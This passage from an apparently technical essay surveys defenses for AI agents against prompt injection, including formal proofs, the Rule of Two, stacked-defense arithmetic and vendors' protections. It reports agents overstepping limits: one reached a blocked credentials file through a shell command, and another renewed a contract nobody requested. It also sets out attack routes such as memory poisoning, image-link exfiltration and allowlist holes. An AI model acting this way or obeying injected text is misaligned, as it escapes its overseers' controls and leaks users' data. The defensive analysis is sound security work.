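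| Conditional Fetch, in which an injected program chooses a page based on a secret | The attacker can't see which page the agent reads | The attacker runs the pages' servers |
| Poisoned Variable, in which an injected program replaces the text of a planned message | A sandbox discards the program's changes | The changes persist |
| Spotlit Summariser, which marks outside text | The model respects the marking | The model obeys marked text |

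Four of the six guarantees depend on what the attacker can observe, so a developer who writes informative error messages could undo one without changing the plan or the policy.

The verdict on Spotlit Summariser follows almost directly from letting the attacker choose the model's behavior, since the attacker can choose a model that obeys marked text. A proof can therefore rely on spotlighting only by assuming what the defense is supposed to achieve. The verdict doesn't measure how well spotlighting works in practice.

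### Leaks that the definition accepts

Relative security compares which secrets the attacker can tell apart, but not how much it learns from one attempt. Suppose the plan lets a stranger guess Alice's four-digit code and replies only "right" or "wrong". For any two codes, some guess would tell them apart. An injection that sends the stranger the whole code is therefore relatively secure, even though one honest guess usually rules out just one of 10,000 possibilities.

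Dongol closes this gap with a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which the reference's input may depend on the attacker's input but not on the secret. The reference then has to use the same guess for every code, and one guess can't distinguish all of them. The fence theorem also gives this stronger guarantee, because the matching reference run reads the same emails.

Removing a permission can also change a verdict from secure to insecure. Suppose the plan includes a message that sends a secret to the attacker, and an injection makes the agent send the same secret by fetching a web page. The agent is relatively secure because the reference reveals the secret too. If the developer disables the planned message, the reference no longer reveals the secret, and the injected fetch counts as a new leak. The attacker learns no more than before, so the verdict is useful only alongside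 a limit on what the plan itself may disclose. Dongol proves that if the reference stays within such a limit, a relatively secure agent does too, so a developer can check the plan without considering injections.

### What lies outside the result

Relative security covers only leaks. If a stranger's document makes the agent delete file 13 and the attacker learns nothing from it, the deletion doesn't violate the definition. Neither does a biased product ranking that only Alice sees.

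The definition also needs a plan to compare against. An agent whose model chooses each call after reading the last result has no fixed plan, so there is no reference agent. This excludes the ordinary agent loop. Dongol also leaves out:

- side channels, such as the pattern of encrypted network traffic
- systems of several agents
- mistakes by the planner
- tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker, which could read private data in a query and tailor its answer to it

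Tool poisoning is also officially out of scope, although Dongol models two reported attacks in which a malicious server hid instructions in a tool's description. The fence stops both attacks if the agent treats the description as outside content.

### What a deployment must establish

The proofs run to about 31,600 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each logical step. Claude Code helped generate the theorems and proofs, which matters less than it would for an informal argument because Isabelle checked all of them. But Isabelle can't determine whether the definitions describe a real agent. A developer still has to make sure that the system meets seven assumptions:

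- **Trusted execution.** An ordinary program carries out the plan, so the model can't skip or change its steps.
- **Complete mediation.** The model reaches tools and outside content only through the monitor, which handles one request at a time.
- **Mediated reads.** Outside content enters the context only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- **Silent denials.** A denied request has no effect that the attacker can see.
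- **Limited observation.** The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps. Showing Alice an answer mustn't load an image from the attacker's server, as happened in EchoLeak.
- **Fresh sessions.** A new session removes everything the model retains from outside content.
- **Trusted channels.** The attacker can't write to a source that the system trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers doesn't qualify.

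SpAIware, a 2024 attack on ChatGPT, violated the assumption about fresh sessions. A web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory. ChatGPT then loaded the instruction into later conversations and leaked the user's messages through image addresses. In Dongol's model, the fence works again if the monitor treats the memory as outside content and withdraws the dangerous tools when the agent loads it.

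### Proofs about labels and memory

Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for agents that don't need a fixed plan. Their proof covers every program in their language, including programs that a model writes during the task. They say that FIDES has such a theorem for one fixed agent loop and that CaMeL has no comparable theorem. When a task needs an exception, the program must explicitly relabel the data, so an auditor can find each exception. Relabeling outside data as trusted doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

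Their theorem doesn't cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. One bit learned this way may be harmless, but Garby and colleagues describe how CaMeL can leak far more. CaMeL tracks labels inside an ordinary retry loop but doesn't track the loop itself. Each retry can reveal whether a policy blocked the last attempt, and enough retries can reveal an entire secret.

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, prove two properties of an agent with persistent memory. The agent can't read outside content in memory until someone confirms it at a gate, which shows the exact text and its source. Under action integrity, every input to a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value the user confirmed for that tool. Reasoning integrity concerns two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that are alike except for the outside content in memory:

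if DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂), then Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

DT is everything the gate displayed and every decision made there. Beh is the agent's behavior, meaning its sequence of memory operations, tool calls and replies. Hidden text in memory can influence that behavior only through the gate. The proof doesn't require inspecting the model's reasoning, because the gate controls what the model can read.

Both properties depend on the decisions at the gate. If Alice confirms a stranger's address as her accountant's, the theorems still hold, but her data goes to the stranger. The agent can also reuse a confirmed address with the same tool for a different message, because the confirmation doesn't cover the purpose or the other inputs. On Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of planted memories, Jiang and colleagues observed no successful attacks when language models made the decisions, but the proof doesn't guarantee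 that result.

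## Whether either protection suffices alone, and how systems combine them

The arguments for protecting only an agent's reasoning or only its actions have premises that fail in ordinary cases. A developer might only limit the agent's actions, because the proofs about agents rule out some kinds of harm even if an attacker fools the model. Another might hope to make the model so reliable that its actions need no limits.

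### The case for securing actions alone

1. An agent can harm the world only through its actions.
2. Every action passes through a monitor that the model can't alter.
3. The monitor's policy forbids every harmful action.
4. So the agent can't do harm, whatever it concludes.

Premise 1 depends on what counts as an action. In the biased headphone ranking example, Alice's assistant makes no forbidden call, and Alice buys the wrong pair herself. The premise holds if every answer counts as an action, but then the policy in premise 3 has to forbid bad advice, and the monitor would need a way to determine which headphones are best.

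A reasoning trace stored in a log can also leak without a tool call, but a fixed rule about who may read the log prevents this.

Premise 2 fails if a tool does more than its description says, like the image generator that copies login keys by a route the monitor doesn't see. Agents also find routes of their own. Willison describes a demonstration against Antigravity, Google's coding tool, in which the agent's file tools blocked it from opening a protected credentials file, and the agent reasoned that a shell command might work instead. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security described attacks in which the agent's output redefined the limits of its sandbox.

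Premise 3 is the hardest to satisfy, because whether a call is harmful often depends on facts outside the call. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, point out that sending an email after reading a document is sometimes what the user asked for and sometimes data theft. A simple rule has to treat both cases the same way.

The problem can arise without an attacker. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an invoice-processing agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to continue its work. The policy allows the vendor and the amount, but renewing commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A rule requiring approval for new commitments would stop this, but only if someone had anticipated the need for it.

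The premises can be close to true for an agent with a narrow job. If an assistant can only move Alice's mail between folders, a short policy covers nearly everything it could do wrong. The argument gets weaker as the agent becomes more useful, because it is permitted more actions that could be harmful in some context.

### The case for securing reasoning alone

1. An agent does only what it has concluded it should do.
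2. Neither hostile text nor a mistake can corrupt its conclusions.
3. Its reasoning doesn't reveal private information to the wrong people.
4. So the agent can't do harm, even with unlimited permissions.

No developer has shown that premise 2 is true of any model. Adaptive attacks broke all twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues tried, and a swarm of attacking agents eventually got past Gemini 4 Argon in 34 of 100 scenarios. An agent can also leak information by mistake, without an attacker. In an example from Díaz and colleagues, a user asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update", and the agent sends confidential information to the wrong Mike.

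Premise 3 doesn't hold either. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, even the most discreet model exposed someone's record in its trace in 3% of replies.

A future model that never mistook data for instructions and never reasoned badly could still act on false information. Willison imagines a coding agent that follows a software package's documentation and downloads a helper program before running the tests. Developers routinely follow such steps. If the helper is malicious, it steals whatever data it can reach, even though each of the agent's decisions was reasonable given what it knew. This also violates premise 1, because the helper does things the agent never decided to do.

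A very cautious agent might inspect the helper first, but inspection can miss hidden behavior. An agent that refused all unfamiliar code would be bad at programming. Keeping valuable credentials off the machine would limit the loss even if the agent missed the problem.

A spending limit that lets a bad payment through still caps the amount, but nothing in a model's judgment caps the loss when that judgment fails. A developer who could use only one kind of protection would therefore usually do better to limit the agent's actions, except where the agent's main product is advice.

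### Agents as customer service staff

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), published in March, reaches a similar view by comparing agents with employees:

1. The most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a fraudster manipulates a person with a plausible story.
2. Companies don't expect customer service staff to see through every story. They cap the refunds an employee can give and flag suspicious messages.
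3. An agent is in the same position as those employees, because it works for one party while outsiders try to mislead it.
4. So developers should design the system to limit the harm when an agent is deceived.

As evidence for the first premise, OpenAI describes an email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looked like a routine follow-up on a company restructuring, and in testing the attack worked 50% of the time when a user asked for research on the day's mail. OpenAI says filters on incoming text usually miss such attacks because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context.

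The comparison with human fraud can mislead, however. Clerks differ from one another, so a story that fools one may fail with the next, who may report it. Copies of the same model share the same weaknesses, and an attacker can practice on a private copy. People also tend to stop when something seems outside their job. OpenAI's enterprise guide says that an agent may continue where a person or a conventional program would stop, and that it works at software speed.

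Clerks and models also make different mistakes. A fraudster has to make a clerk believe something false. In Ye and colleagues' account of role confusion, a prompt injection can succeed because the model treats a stranger's text as if it came from its user, a mistake that a clerk reading a letter hardly ever makes.

These differences mostly strengthen OpenAI's conclusion, since a system that is easier to deceive in bulk needs limits even more. But they weaken its practical advice to implement the controls a human would have in a similar situation. A refund cap of $50 per conversation may be enough for one clerk. If an agent handles 10,000 conversations at once, the same cap allows $500,000 in losses, so the company would also need a cap on total refunds. Fogel makes a related point about controls designed for human operators. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in some attacks, a list of pre-approved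 commands helped the attacker because it already contained the commands the attack needed.

### Eleven defenses against four properties

Qu and colleagues used their four integrity properties to score eleven defenses. "Full" means the defense provably enforces the property, and "partial" means it has a relevant mechanism that an attacker could feasibly get around. The last five defenses in the table were built for OpenClaw and its third-party skills.

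| Defense | Main method | Instruction | Data flow | Judgment | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | A language model removes injections | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| PIA-Detection | A small classifier detects injections | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| TaskShield | A language model checks calls against the task | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Progent | Written policies restrict calls | Partial | Only what the policy specifies | None | None |
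| CaMeL | Plans before reading and labels data | Full | Full | None | None |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then a language model checks deviations | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| NemoClaw | Sandbox | None | None | None | Partial |
| IronClaw | Isolated tools, filters and policies | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| SeClaw | Audits of skills, rules and filters | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
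| SafeClaw-R | Checks actions and replaces unsafe skills | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| SecureClaw | Audits, monitors and behavioral rules | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

No defense fully enforces judgment integrity or tool integrity. Systems that control how the agent constructs its calls generally trust the tools. The OpenClaw defenses do more to contain tools but protect everything else only with heuristics.

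Qu and colleagues conclude that neither kind of protection covers what the other misses. An agent can choose the right call and still run a malicious skill, and a well-confined tool can still do harm if the agent calls it for the wrong reason or with the wrong inputs. They group CaMeL's planning with Progent's limits on calls, so their division doesn't quite match the one between reasoning security and action security. Their conclusion therefore also means that even an agent with sound planning and a strict monitor needs protection from its own tools.

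The researchers based the scores on their own judgment of how each system works and ran no attacks to test them. "Partial" covers a wide range, including both PromptArmor, which flagged fewer than a third of attacks when Shah and colleagues ran it on a small model, and TaskShield, which cut the success rate of static attacks to 2.1%. Even the "full" scores are open to dispute, because Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL's label tracking.

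The table is most useful for finding what a combination would lack. By these scores, a developer who ran CaMeL inside NemoClaw's sandbox would have strong control of instructions and data, some containment of tools and no protection of judgment. Adding an injection detector would raise the judgment score only to "partial", because it would not protect against a biased review that contains no instruction. SeClaw and SecureClaw have a mechanism in every column, but an attacker might get around any of them.

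Qu and colleagues present the four properties as a target, in response to a possible objection that meeting all four is too much to ask of a practical system. Software verification researchers similarly define correctness for whole programs, even though large programs are still hard to prove correct.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers who can't prevent an agent from being deceived can make deception less dangerous by removing at least one of the three capabilities that together exposed Alice's account number: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

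Alice's mail tool supplies the first two capabilities, because her inbox contains private messages and anyone can write to it. Some tools, such as a GitHub connector, supply all three. Willison thinks outside communication is usually the easiest capability to restrict. He is skeptical of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

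- **A**: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B**: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C**: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third capability, because deleting a file counts even if no data leaves. Alice could satisfy the rule in three ways:

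| Property restricted | What her assistant does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reads mail only from people she trusts | An attacker writes from a trusted person's hacked account |
| B | Handles only a public inquiries address, with no private mail | A stranger gets it to send insulting replies |
| C | Writes only to trusted recipients, or shows her each draft for approval | A false summary misleads her, or she approves a bad draft without reading it |

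Restricting C is probably the least inconvenient option for Alice. She wants an assistant that reads mail from strangers and has access to her private data, and she can check a few outgoing messages a day. A company that sends thousands of messages could not check them all, so it might keep private data away from the agent instead.

Meta also allows an agent to switch pairs during a session. The agent might browse the web without private data, then permanently disable outside communication before opening internal systems. Dongol's Middle Fence works in much the same way, and it shows that the agent's memory must not contain anything worth stealing before such a switch.

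In an addition to *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objects to one of the pairs, arguing that untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm even without private data. The insulting replies in the table are a mild case, and an agent that could delete a public project would be a worse one. He concedes that making an exception for that pair would make the rule less simple. Fogel likewise says research has already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties present. He considers both rules helpful for reducing damage, but not complete defenses.

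It is also difficult to count the properties correctly. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval. Although the user was the only recipient, the messages could contain images from outside websites, so opening one could send data to an attacker, including links for downloading the user's files. The agent's designers had apparently not counted this as outside communication.

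Meta intends the rule to prevent the most severe results of prompt injection, and doesn't claim that it covers other problems, such as the agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers. Removing untrusted input, for instance, would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

### What happens when defenses are stacked

If one defense sometimes fails, a second can catch part of what gets through. Let m be the chance that an attack fools the model, and let c be the chance that the monitor misses an attack that has fooled the model. The chance that an attempt causes harm is

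m × c

A model that resists 95% of attacks has m = 5%. If the monitor catches 90% of attacks and its failures are independent of the model's, c = 10%, and 0.5% of attacks get past both.

But the monitor may also tend to miss the attacks that fool the model. If it misses 60% of those, 3% of all attacks get through, six times as many as if the two failed independently. The monitor could still catch 90% of all attacks if it missed only about 7% of the ones the model resists. So its overall catch rate doesn't show how much protection it adds to the model's own.

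Chennabasappa and colleagues' AgentDojo results allow a rough check of whether the two defenses fail independently. Attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time with no defense, 7.5% with PromptGuard 2 and 2.9% with AlignmentCheck. If the defenses failed independently, the success rate with both would be (7.5% × 2.9%) / 17.6%, or about 1.2%. The measured rate was 1.8%, so they seem to have shared some weaknesses. Those attacks were static, and an attacker who searched for text that got past both defenses would probably make their failures overlap more.

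With GPT-5.6 Sol, c for Codex's automatic review is 5.83 / 19.03, or about 31%, so the review stopped roughly 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model and not adapted to the reviewer.

Repeated attempts wear down a combined defense as they do a single one. At 0.5% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is

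1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

At 3% per attempt, it is about 99.8%. Another learned check would lower these figures, but a patient attacker could make up for it with more attempts.

A correct fixed rule doesn't weaken under repeated attacks. If Alice's assistant can send mail only to her accountant, the two-hundredth attempt to write to a stranger fails just as the first did. If the rule has a flaw, however, an attacker who finds it can succeed every time until someone repairs the rule.

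Willison collects several such holes:

- Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, could connect only to approved domains. One was Anthropic's own service, where an attacker could have an account and receive the user's files.
- Salesforce's agent displayed images only from approved domains. The registration of one had expired, so researchers bought it and collected the data.
- Claude's web tool could open only addresses from the user or from search results, but it also accepted links on pages it had already fetched. A researcher's website used a chain of links to obtain the user's name, city and employer.

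Anthropic fixed the last vulnerability by removing that permission, and Salesforce corrected its list. As these repairs show, a developer using fixed rules can find the faulty line, correct it, and know that the same attack route is closed, whereas retraining a model gives no comparable assurance.

The two kinds of defense work best when the developer uses learned checks to make successful attacks rare and fixed rules to limit the damage from each success. If 0.5% of attacks succeed, 200 attempts produce one success on average. With a fixed rule that caps each fraudulent payment at $50, the expected loss from those attempts is at most $50. Without the cap, a single success could empty the account.

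### How companies combine them

The large AI companies all use some protection of each kind, though they have published very different amounts of evidence.

| Company | Protects reasoning | Protects actions | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Training on attacks; classifiers that screen text | Policy engines; user confirmation | With outside defenses on, attackers broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios |
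| OpenAI | Training on attacks | Safe Url; sandboxes; automatic review in Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex: 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access, 5.83% with review |
| Anthropic | Training on attacks; probes that add warnings | Action classifier; permission rules; sandbox | No successes in 720 attempts with auto mode on |
| Microsoft | Spotlighting; hidden variables in FIDES | FIDES policies on tool calls | No policy-breaking attack succeeded against FIDES on AgentDojo |

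The results come from different tests and can't be used to rank the companies.

Díaz and colleagues at Google argue that conventional controls lack the context an agent needs and that a model's own judgment offers no guarantee. They therefore put a policy engine, a program outside the model, between the agent and its tools. It might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user about those between $100 and $500. It can also consider the agent's history, for example by requiring approval to send outside mail after the agent has read data from a suspicious source.

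On the reasoning side, Díaz and colleagues describe training on attacks, classifiers that screen text, and models that predict whether a plan will end badly. A prediction of a bad outcome can trigger stricter rules, but no prediction can loosen the fixed limits. If the prediction is wrong, the agent loses some usefulness, but the basic limits remain. They report no measurements of the combined system. The result in the table comes from Kurakin and colleagues' smaller test, in which each attack had only 25 attempts.

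OpenAI analyzes attacks in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a way to influence the agent, such as a web page, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link. Most attacks OpenAI knows of try to make ChatGPT send information from a conversation to an outsider, and most fail because the model refuses. Safe Url covers cases in which the attack persuades the model. Apps that ChatGPT builds run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent.

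For people at higher risk, OpenAI added Lockdown Mode, which began reaching personal accounts in June 2026. It removes much of the third part of Willison's trifecta. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, it turns off live browsing, agent mode, deep research and file downloads, among other features. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer. Willison welcomes the design because the limits don't depend on a model's judgment, but he infers that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief.

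According to OpenAI's enterprise guide, "no single control layer can determine that an action is safe." The guide distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment threshold, from advisory checks, such as a model that recommends a second look. An advisory check should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

In the guide's main example, a coding agent fixing a bug finds instructions in the project to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The project's rules block both changes, and the agent can propose a fix but not deploy it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but a person or another control has to act before the proposal affects customers.

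The guide also warns against relying on approval at the last step. If an agent reads sensitive customer records and drafts a reply, a person can stop the reply, but the agent has already read the records and may have another permitted way to send the data out. A company therefore has to limit what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, probes check material from web pages, files and tools for signs of an injection. If they find any, the program adds a warning to Claude's context, which protects the reasoning. The user's permission rules apply before the action classifier does, but auto mode sets aside rules that would allow almost any code to run. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside, even at the user's request, but a model still has to recognize that an action is one of these.

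Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. In response, Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The improvement came largely from better information about where data would go, which a command alone often doesn't show.

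The 720 failed attacks are weak evidence for the combination, since almost none succeeded without the safeguards either. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, claimed in August 2026 to have an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but he still prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that would do serious harm.

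Microsoft's FIDES protects only agents whose developers choose to add it, and those agents complete considerably fewer tasks. The leak through Copilot Cowork also shows why FIDES's labels would have to follow data beyond the tool call. The policy would need to cover what the user's mail program does when it displays the message.
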